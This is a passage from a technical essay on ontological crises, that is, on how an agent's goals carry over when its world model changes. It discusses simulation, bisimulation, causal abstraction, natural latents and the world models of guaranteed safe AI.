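De Blanc describes his criterion as combining bisimulation with Kullback–Leibler divergence, and says bisimulation means that either model can simulate the other. That is mutual simulation, which, unlike bisimulation, may use a different relation in each direction. φ and ψ are also separate maps, and the objective does not force them to be inverses. De Blanc only observes that, in the corridor example, translating a state and then back nearly recovers the original.

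This is true for most positions but not for the middle of the new corridor. Position 3 returns to itself with probability 0.276, to position 2 with 0.360 and to position 4 with 0.355. Some loss is unavoidable because no translation from five positions to four and back can recover all five.

In models of this kind, a label-preserving simulation in one direction is already a bisimulation, so the difference between simulation and bisimulation would not matter if the simulation were exact. But the objective does not check whether φ and ψ form such a relation, and its only labels are sensor readings. This matters when the agent cares about something it cannot observe.

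For example, suppose a closed box contains a coin, the agent can only wait, and its sensor always gives the same reading. The coin never moves in the old model but turns over at every step in the new one. Let φ exchange heads and tails, and let ψ leave them unchanged.

- To predict the new model from heads, φ gives tails, the old model keeps tails, and ψ leaves it as tails. The new model also moves from heads to tails.
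- To predict the old model from heads, ψ leaves it as heads, the new model turns it to tails, and φ changes this back to heads. The old model also stays at heads.

The same holds from tails, and the sensor readings always agree, so the objective is exactly zero. But if U is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the old model predicts a constant utility, while U∘φ alternates between 0 and 1 in the new model. If utilities count as labels, no simulation can relate a state whose utility never changes to one whose utility keeps changing.

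Requiring ψ to be the inverse of φ would exclude this translation. If the models matched perfectly, the new model would then be the old one with its states renamed, so its coin could not move either. The requirement also makes longer predictions reliable. Two steps of the new model correspond to ψT₀φψT₀φ, which simplifies to ψT₀T₀φ if φψ is the identity. In the coin example, φψ exchanges heads and tails, so a two-step prediction that translates only at the beginning and the end is wrong.

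### A utility for any map

U∘φ assigns a utility to every new state, whatever φ is. For example, if φ maps every position in the new corridor to the old right end, U∘φ is 1 everywhere, and the agent has no reason to move. So getting a utility function from U∘φ is no evidence that the translation is right.

One can require φ to respect the dynamics, meaning that translating a state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step first and then translating:

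> T₀ᵃφ = φT₁ᵃ for every action a.

*Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams* uses an approximate version of this condition to describe a good simplified model of the world. When the condition holds exactly, any fixed sequence of actions has the same expected utility in both models. For action a followed by b, the new model gives UφT₁ᵇT₁ᵃ, where U is a row of utilities. Moving φ past one transition at a time turns this into UT₀ᵇT₀ᵃφ, which is the old model's expected utility from the translated starting state.

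No φ satisfies the condition for the corridors. Moving left changes nothing at the new left end, so φ must send it to the old left end, the only place where moving left changes nothing in the old model. Moves to the right then force φ to send new positions 2, 3 and 4 to old positions 2, 3 and 4. By the same reasoning, φ must send the new right end to the old right end, and one move left from there forces φ to send new position 4 to old position 3, which contradicts the requirement that it go to old position 4.

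Respecting the dynamics is not sufficient either. If the old model has a goal state that no action can change, φ can send every new state to it. The condition then holds exactly, and every new state gets the goal's utility. *Good ontologies* raises a similar concern about translating an AI system's model into a human's. A map chosen only to make the two models agree can describe a world that is easy to predict but unrelated to the actual one. De Blanc's sensor terms help exclude such maps, but only as far as the sensors distinguish the states.

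### Where the map should come from

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and notes that it is not computationally tractable for large models. In the discussion thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader considers any search for a specific algorithm premature because changing ontologies involves so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asks why de Blanc uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The penalty is infinite if a translated prediction rules out something that the other model allows, but finite if it only allows too much. Each term therefore has a direction, as simulation does, although the objective adds terms for both directions.

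A more basic objection is that the agent should not have to construct φ from the two models. Evidence that leads a scientist to adopt a new theory usually also shows how that theory corresponds to the old one. Special relativity, for example, replaced one set of possible velocities with another and also came with rules for combining velocities and for calculating the effect of an acceleration.

This objection has some force in the corridor example. An agent that discovers a fifth position presumably found it in a particular place, perhaps by walking past what it took to be position 3. De Blanc's method uses only the finished models, so it ignores this information. The objective also rewards φ for making the old model's predictions look accurate, even though the agent changed models because some of those predictions were wrong. But evidence may not settle every case, particularly when an agent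 learns a new model as a whole and nobody has recorded how the new states relate to the old ones.

Even a correct φ may not determine the new utilities. Suppose the old model has positions 0 to 9, with utility equal to position, and the new model has positions 0 to 99. If φ drops the last digit, 90 and 99 have the same utility, although an agent that wanted to get as far as possible would probably prefer 99. A stochastic φ could smooth out the jumps between tens. Alternatively, the agent could choose the smoothest or simplest new utility function that averages to the old utility over the new positions matching each old one. Either way, the agent needs a preference about how to extend its goal, which the old utility function does not provide.

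Shared data can also constrain the translation. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, represent a human's ontology as a function that, for each trajectory of an AI system, assigns a strength to each feature. They consider linear translations from another model's features to the human's. Since both sets of features describe the same trajectories and observations, the translation has to fit those data as well as the two models' internal structure.

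Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when a translation must exist, whatever hidden variables the new model uses. They assume that both models give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂, and that each model's hidden variable accounts for all the dependence between them. A hidden variable of the old model is natural if either observation alone is also enough to determine its value. Any information shared by X₁ and X₂ has to pass through the new model's hidden variable, so the new variable determines the old one, which gives a map in the same direction as φ.

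The condition is also necessary for such a guarantee, because the new model could use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, and the old variable would have to be a function of whichever one it used. The theorem also has an approximate version. Their example of a natural variable is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which one can determine from any of several well-separated parts. De Blanc's temperature goal might therefore survive the change to a quantum model, provided that the two models agree about the relevant observations. The two corridors disagree about the sensor readings after three moves, so the theorem does not supply a translation based on those readings. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still lists as an open question whether models with identical predictions must have translatable internal variables, and describes natural latents as a first answer.

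### Imperfect morphisms

Stuart Armstrong's account takes the correspondence as given and measures how well the two models fit it. In *Generalised models*, a model consists of a set of features, such as pressure and temperature, and a distribution Q over worlds, which are combinations of feature values. A morphism between two models is a relation r between their worlds that meets some condition on their distributions Q₀ and Q₁. Under the strictest condition relevant here, called Q-preserving, every set X of old worlds satisfies

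> Q₀(X) ≤ Q₁(r(X)),

where r(X) contains all new worlds related to a member of X, and the same inequality holds in the other direction. This is the bottleneck test for couplings of probabilistic steps. The corresponding coupling is what Armstrong calls the underlying model, a distribution over related pairs of worlds that has Q₀ and Q₁ as its marginals. Both models are then consistent descriptions of one reality. *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* points out that the comparison assumes from the outset that both describe the same external world.

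Newtonian mechanics and relativity do not fit together this well. They nearly agree at low energies, and where they diverge, relativity is more accurate. *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism* (Armstrong, 2021) therefore requires only that every world with positive probability is related to some world with positive probability in the other model. L(r) is the smallest total change to Q₀ and Q₁, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, that would make r Q-preserving. It is zero exactly when r is already Q-preserving. When an agent changes models twice, the L of the combined relation is at most the sum of the L values for the two separate relations, just as errors add up in approximate simulation.

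Armstrong proves that for any α between 0 and 1 there is an underlying model whose marginals differ from Q₀ by αL(r) and from Q₁ by (1 − α)L(r). Setting α = 1 treats the new model as correct and the old one as an approximation, and setting α = 0 does the reverse. He proposes L(r) as a measure of how severe an ontological crisis is. L(r) is low if the models make similar predictions, or if they disagree only about unlikely situations.

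But an unlikely situation can matter a lot to an agent. Suppose the old model assigns a 0.1 per cent chance to a robot falling down the stairs, and the new one assigns 0.3 per cent. If r relates falls to falls and safe outcomes to safe outcomes, L(r) is only 0.004, but with a utility of −1,000 for a fall and 0 otherwise, the expected utility drops from −1 to −3.

L(r) also has no direction, because reversing r doesn't change it, and the definition of a model includes no actions or steps. So a relation with L(r) = 0 need not be a simulation. Armstrong does treat direction in *Generalised models as a category*, where a refinement uses a partial function from new worlds to old ones that covers every old world. Some new worlds may therefore have no old counterpart. De Blanc's φ, however, has to translate every new state into the old model, even one unlike anything the agent had considered. In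 slides for a talk, Armstrong lists among the formalism's weaknesses that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand".

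## Which direction a new world model should stand in to the old one

A translation map gives an old goal a meaning in the new model, but it does not show whether the agent can still achieve that goal. That depends on which behaviours the two models share. Let O be the old model and N the new one. We assume a correct map φ has already determined which new states are targets or hazards, so both models use the same labels. The candidate relations are N ⊑ O (the new model refines the old), O ⊑ N (the new model simulates the old) and N ~ O (the two are bisimilar).

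### The case for each relation

A delivery robot has to cross a river from the west bank to the east bank without falling in. In its old model, O, a ferry may land at either of two piers. The robot then learns that the ferry always lands at the northern one. The new model, N, has lost some runs and gained none, so N ⊑ O. Every prohibition carries over, so an owner who has proved that no run of O ends in the river need not prove it again for N. This relation suits an agent that starts with a cautious model, one that includes everything that might happen, and removes possibilities as evidence rules them out. Its weakness is that it allows the robot to lose any of its abilities. If the robot could wait on the west bank in O, a model in which it can only wait there also refines O.

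Next the robot discovers a footbridge. N has all the runs of O and some new ones, so O ⊑ N, and every place that was reachable before is still reachable. There is a good case for this direction too, because people build agents to get things done and expect a new theory to account for the successes of the old one. If the robot learns that the ferry can sink, O ⊑ N still holds, because this just adds a run to N that ends in the river. But a robot that has to be sure of arriving needs alternating simulation, which fails if the ferry can sink and there is no other way across.

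Bisimulation preserves prohibitions, possibilities and goals that mix the two. It is best suited to a change of concepts that leaves predictions unchanged. N may describe the depth and current at every point of the river where O has only "river", and the two can still be bisimilar because the labels leave out the extra detail. If the new vocabulary can express the old beliefs, an agent might split a change of model into two steps, first restating those beliefs in the new vocabulary and then revising them. It would translate its goals in the first step, where bisimulation holds. This split is not always possible. Newtonian mechanics, for example, allows a ship to travel faster than light, and relativity has no state for such a ship. The second step breaks bisimulation, which allows no correction at the level of detail that the labels record. For example, O and N are not bisimilar if they disagree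 about whether the ferry can sink.

### Goals and the relations they need

For each type of goal, the table gives the weakest of the relations described so far that carries every goal of that type from O to N.

| Goal | Weakest relation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a hazard | Every finite trace of N is a trace of O (N ⊑ O is enough) | If N could reach the hazard, O could reach it by the same trace. |
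| Be able to reach a target | Every finite trace of O is a trace of N (O ⊑ N is enough) | N can repeat the trace by which O reaches the target. |
| Guarantee a target against the environment | Alternating trace containment from O to N (O ⊑ₐ N is enough) | For each old strategy, N has a strategy that produces only traces the old one could produce, and all of these reach the target. |
| Keep a target reachable | 2-nested simulation, N ⊑₂ O (bisimulation is enough) | Every state that N can reach simulates a state of O from which the target is reachable. |
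| Rank policies by expected utility | Probabilistic bisimulation with utilities as labels | Matched states earn the same utility under the same actions, now and later. |

Computer scientists and control engineers proved the underlying results for programs and controllers. Applying them to an agent that replaces its world model is an extrapolation that assumes φ is correct.

Prohibitions and possibilities need opposite inclusions, so an agent with goals of both kinds needs both inclusions. Keeping a target reachable requires more than the two inclusions but less than bisimulation. The relation ⊑₂ is enough. If N ⊑₂ O, each state n that N can reach has a matching reachable state o in O, and n simulates o, so if the target is reachable from o, it is also reachable from n. The relation fails in the trap example, as it should, because the trap would have to simulate a state that can still reach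 the goal. If O is a partial model with may and must steps, modal refinement is also enough, provided the goal is definitely true in O.

An ordered simulation only bounds the best policy's expected utility, and the best policy itself may change. Bisimulation avoids this while still letting the agent ignore irrelevant detail. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020) gives the example of a relation that groups observations of a room by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper. If a robot's new model adds the wallpaper's pattern, its ranking of policies stays the same. If the new model adds that some dishes crack in hot water, the models are no longer bisimilar and the ranking may change. Preserving the ranking doesn't quite require equal utilities, since multiplying them all by the same positive number also preserves it.

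### Newly discovered hazards

When the robot learns that the ferry can sink, N has a run that ends in the river and O has none. O cannot match that run, so N ⊑ O is false. The same happens whenever N contradicts a prohibition that O guaranteed. No relation could preserve that guarantee, because it is no longer true in N. The preservation theorem carries prohibitions from O to N only when the discovery contains no new hazard, so it is least helpful when the agent most needs help. The agent also has to compare the models to find out whether there is a new hazard.

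Making N ⊑ O a condition for accepting a new model would be a serious mistake, because the agent would reject every model that contains a new hazard and go on using the ferry. The comparison works better as an alarm. If N ⊑ O fails because of a new hazard, Alice can win the simulation game by playing the run that O lacks, in this case boarding the ferry and sinking. The agent can then check which of its prohibitions this run violates. N ⊑ O can also fail when nothing has become more dangerous, for example if the labels record sounds and the ferry has a new horn.

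Many discoveries remove some behaviours and add others. If we learn that the ferry has stopped running but there is a footbridge, neither the old model nor the new one simulates the other. For deterministic models in which every action is always available, every correction has this effect. Such a model predicts one sequence of labels for each sequence of actions, so correcting a prediction means dropping one sequence and adding another. This happens in de Blanc's corridors. It also happens in ordinary Markov decision processes, where simulation in one direction implies bisimilarity, so after any correction of the probabilities that matter, neither model simulates the other.

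### A common abstraction of the two corridors

If neither model simulates the other, a third, coarser model may simulate both. For the corridors with four and five positions, three states are enough:

| State | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|
| Left end | left end | middle |
| Middle | left end or middle | middle or right end |
| Right end | middle | right end |

"Middle" matches positions 2 and 3 in the old corridor and positions 2, 3 and 4 in the new one. Each move between positions then has a counterpart in the three-state model, and the sensor readings agree, so this model simulates both corridors. One can also describe the match by a pair of maps, one from sets of positions to abstract states and one back. *A short note on Simulation and Abstraction* (2013) explains how such a pair, called a Galois connection, provides the basis for a simulation relation. When the agent discovers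 the fifth position, position 4 becomes part of the middle and position 5 becomes the right end, so the agent has to change both maps but not the three-state model.

In the three-state model, an agent that always moves right stays at the right end once it gets there, on every run. This is a claim about all runs, so it carries over to both corridors, and the agent does not have to reconsider it after the discovery.

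The three-state model can't be used to prove that the agent eventually reaches the right end, because in one of its runs the agent keeps moving right but stays in the middle forever. In both corridors the agent always arrives, so the abstraction has lost a guarantee that was true before and after the discovery. Both corridors satisfy a fairness constraint that rules out endless moves to the right within the middle, so adding this constraint to the model would restore the guarantee. "Arrive within three moves" would still be unprovable, which is correct because it is false in the longer corridor.

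A more precise common abstraction places the two corridors side by side as one system with two possible starting states. It satisfies exactly those universal goals that hold in both corridors, including "arrive within four moves". But an agent can build it only after it has the new model, and by then it could check its goals in that model directly. The three-state model doesn't require the new one. It simulates every corridor with at least three positions, so goals proved in it would still hold if the agent discovered a fifth position or a fiftieth, but not if it discovered a passage leading straight from the left end to the right end.

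De Blanc also considers preparing for discoveries in advance. He expects that in practice an agent would have a probability distribution over many models, perhaps a family that its programmers describe by a few parameters, such as the length of a corridor. The programmers would define utilities on one model and translate them to all the others before turning the agent on. He also suggests that one might drop the distinction between uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about the state, and use a single model with utilities for only some of its states. The two corridors side by side are a small example of such a model. An agent that started with it would learn which corridor it was in without having to replace the model.

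Bisimulation can be combined with correction if the old world model is a family of models. *Abstraction of Nondeterministic Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2023) compares logical theories, each of which has many models. A high-level theory is a sound abstraction of a low-level one if every model of the low-level theory has a bisimilar model of the high-level theory. If we take the old theory as the high-level one, "the corridor has between four and ten positions" is a sound abstraction of "the corridor has five positions". Any goal that bisimulation preserves and that holds in every old model then also holds in every new one, including goals such as keeping a target reachable. The agent learns by selecting among the old models and doesn't have to correct any of them, unless it finds a corridor whose length is outside the old range, such as one with eleven positions.

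### Causal abstraction

Research on causal abstraction deals with a similar problem, namely when a coarse model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a detailed one. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use models in which equations determine the value of each variable from other variables and from a context, which stands for everything outside the model. An intervention sets some variables to chosen values. A map τ takes low-level states to high-level states, and there are two ways to get from a low-level context u and intervention i to a high-level outcome:

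- Compute the low-level outcome and translate it with τ.
- Translate the context and the intervention, and compute the high-level outcome.

The high-level model H is an abstraction of the low-level model L if both ways always give the same result:

> τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ′(u), ω(i)),

where τ′ translates contexts and ω translates interventions. In one of their examples, 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The high-level model records only the number of votes in favour from each of three groups of 33, and who won. It can answer questions about the advertisements, but not about making voter 3 vote in favour, because that intervention has no high-level counterpart.

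Beckers and Halpern compare two descriptions of one system, not an agent's successive beliefs. To apply their definition to a change of world model, we can take N as the low-level model and O as the high-level one. The map τ then runs in the same direction as φ, and the equation above requires φ to respect the dynamics.

Beckers and Halpern also add two requirements to an earlier definition, and both affect direction. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, and the two variables are independent in the second. Under a weaker definition that lets the modeller choose ω freely, each model is a transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern object that different models should not be abstractions of each other, and they rule this out by deriving ω from τ. Mutual simulation, by contrast, can hold between models that differ in important ways.

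The second requirement is that τ be surjective, meaning that every high-level state has a low-level counterpart. Without it, H could contain an extra switch that is on in every state τ maps to, and H could behave arbitrarily when the switch is off. Simulation allows the simulating model to have such extra behaviour. If N ⊑ O, the old model may include states that N rules out, such as ones where ships travel faster than light. Because causal abstraction requires surjectivity and exact agreement, it is closer to bisimulation than to refinement. An old model that wrongly predicts the effect of an allowed intervention is not an abstraction of the new one.

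The new model may also contain interventions that the old one cannot express. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, L describes an object by its velocity, height and mass, and H by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass corresponds to the empty intervention in H, because suitable velocities and heights still make every combination of energies possible. But changing the mass changes both energies, so H wrongly predicts no change. Beckers and Halpern restore the abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three low-level variables together. An agent that has just learned how to change an object's mass cannot rely on that restriction.

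Later work relaxes the demand for exact agreement. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a high-level model of El Niño that other researchers had learned from wind and sea-surface temperatures on a grid of points in the Pacific. The model's predictions were informative but approximate, so the paper extends the definition to approximate abstractions. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) derives a measure of how far a coarse model is from being a valid abstraction. The size of an error does not show its direction, so overlooking a real hazard and predicting a nonexistent one can count as equally large errors.

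Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most definitions of causal abstraction fail when several low-level interventions have different effects but correspond to the same high-level one. This happens in the three-state corridor, where moving right from "middle" may or may not lead to the right end. Simulation handles this by listing both outcomes, while Xia and Bareinboim introduce a more general kind of abstraction, called projected abstraction. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) shows that nondeterministic causal models arise even in simple cases and suggests using them to generalise causal abstraction, but leaves the details to future work. This could allow a high-level model to include more outcomes than the low-level one, as simulation does.

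Even exact agreement may not be enough to translate a goal. It does not show where the low-level model represents each high-level variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) observes. An agent whose goal mentions temperature needs to know which of its new variables make up the temperature. Constructive abstraction, the most restrictive of Beckers and Halpern's definitions, provides this by assigning each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) shows that one can describe this correspondence either "upward", by translating low-level interventions into high-level ones, or "downward", starting from the high-level variables. According to *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025), some strong abstractions, the next most restrictive kind, have no such grouping.

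### Natural latents

In Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the new model's hidden variable determines the old model's hidden variable if the old variable is natural. They claim that scientists can use this to make their concepts compatible with future theories. This requires the old theory to predict two parts of the world correctly and the new theory to explain all the interactions between those parts.

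Requiring the two models to agree only about the chosen observations leaves more room for correction than bisimulation does. If two thermometer readings are enough to determine the old concept of temperature, that concept can carry over to a new theory that makes different predictions about light.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example of the approximate version, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000 times. The old concept is which side came up more often in the first batch. The second batch reveals this almost perfectly, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits if every bias was equally likely beforehand. Because the bias accounts for all the dependence between the batches, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the old concept to within about 0.12 bits. An agent that preferred coins landing mostly heads could therefore restate its preference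 in a new model that describes coins by their bias. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair, so a goal that depended mainly on those coins would not translate well.

If both models' hidden variables are natural, each determines the other, and the translation works in both directions. To carry a goal across, an agent would still have to compare the behaviours of the two models, because the theorem does not compare what the agent can do in each. For example, the concept of temperature may stay the same while the new model includes the possibility that the heater explodes. A plan to keep the room warm would then violate a prohibition that it satisfied in the old model.

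*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) avoids translating from one model to another. The designer writes specifications of the things that matter, and the agent matches them to structures in whatever model it learns. A specification of a person, for example, could include a name and address, a physical description and photographs. If nothing in the learned model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. This failure is at least noticeable, whereas U∘φ assigns a utility to every new state even when φ is wrong. But a successful match does not show which old guarantees still hold, because the specifications identify objects and do not compare the runs of the two models.

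### World models in guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee requires a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model has to cover all safety-relevant future effects and, if feasible, overestimate them. In the notation above, this means reality ⊑ model, the direction in which prohibitions that hold in the model also hold in reality.

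Their strongest form of world model that still describes specific dynamics is one that engineers have formally verified as a "sound abstraction" of the laws of physics. A footnote defines this term by a condition on a relation between detailed and abstract states. If we compose the maps from left to right and consider sets of possible outcomes, the condition is that we can reach any abstract state by translating first and then taking an abstract step if we can reach it by taking a detailed step and then translating.

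This is the central condition for backward simulation, and Dalrymple and colleagues call the concept "reverse simulation". It therefore supports prohibitions, but not every branching property. As with any backward simulation, every detailed state also needs at least one abstract counterpart, but the footnote omits this requirement. If the relation is a function, these complications disappear and the condition amounts to ordinary simulation.

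Overestimating effects also helps with goals that the system has to achieve, such as household tasks. If a cleaning plan succeeds under every outcome in the model, it also succeeds under the smaller set of outcomes that can really occur. But this holds only if the robot can perform every action in the plan. As in alternating simulation, the model may overestimate what the environment does, but not what the robot can do.

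Dalrymple and colleagues specify how a world model should relate to reality, not how a new model should relate to an old one, but their requirement also affects the second question. If the old model O and the new model N both simulate reality, every prohibition proved in either model holds in reality, however the two models are related. A guarantee proved in O therefore remains sound even if N is too coarse to prove it. If N is accurate and contains a hazard that O excluded, then O never simulated reality, and its guarantee was already unsound before the agent discovered this.

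Nobody can prove that a model simulates the whole world, so Dalrymple and colleagues offer several ways to limit the damage when it does not. If a process is too complex to predict, such as human behaviour, the model can allow a set of behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification for each of them. Designers can also estimate how often the model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a guarantee proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, that bound is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. For models based on physics, the specification can require the system to stay within the range where current theories are accurate.

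In their example of an autonomous vehicle, monitors check during driving whether the assumptions of the world model still hold. If they do not, a backup system takes over, with a less demanding specification and a world model that makes weaker assumptions. A model with weaker assumptions allows more behaviours, so the backup model would normally simulate the main one, as the three-state corridor simulates the two longer ones. When the vehicle meets something its main model excluded, it loses the guarantees that depended on that model but keeps those proved in the backup model, provided the backup model allows for what happened.
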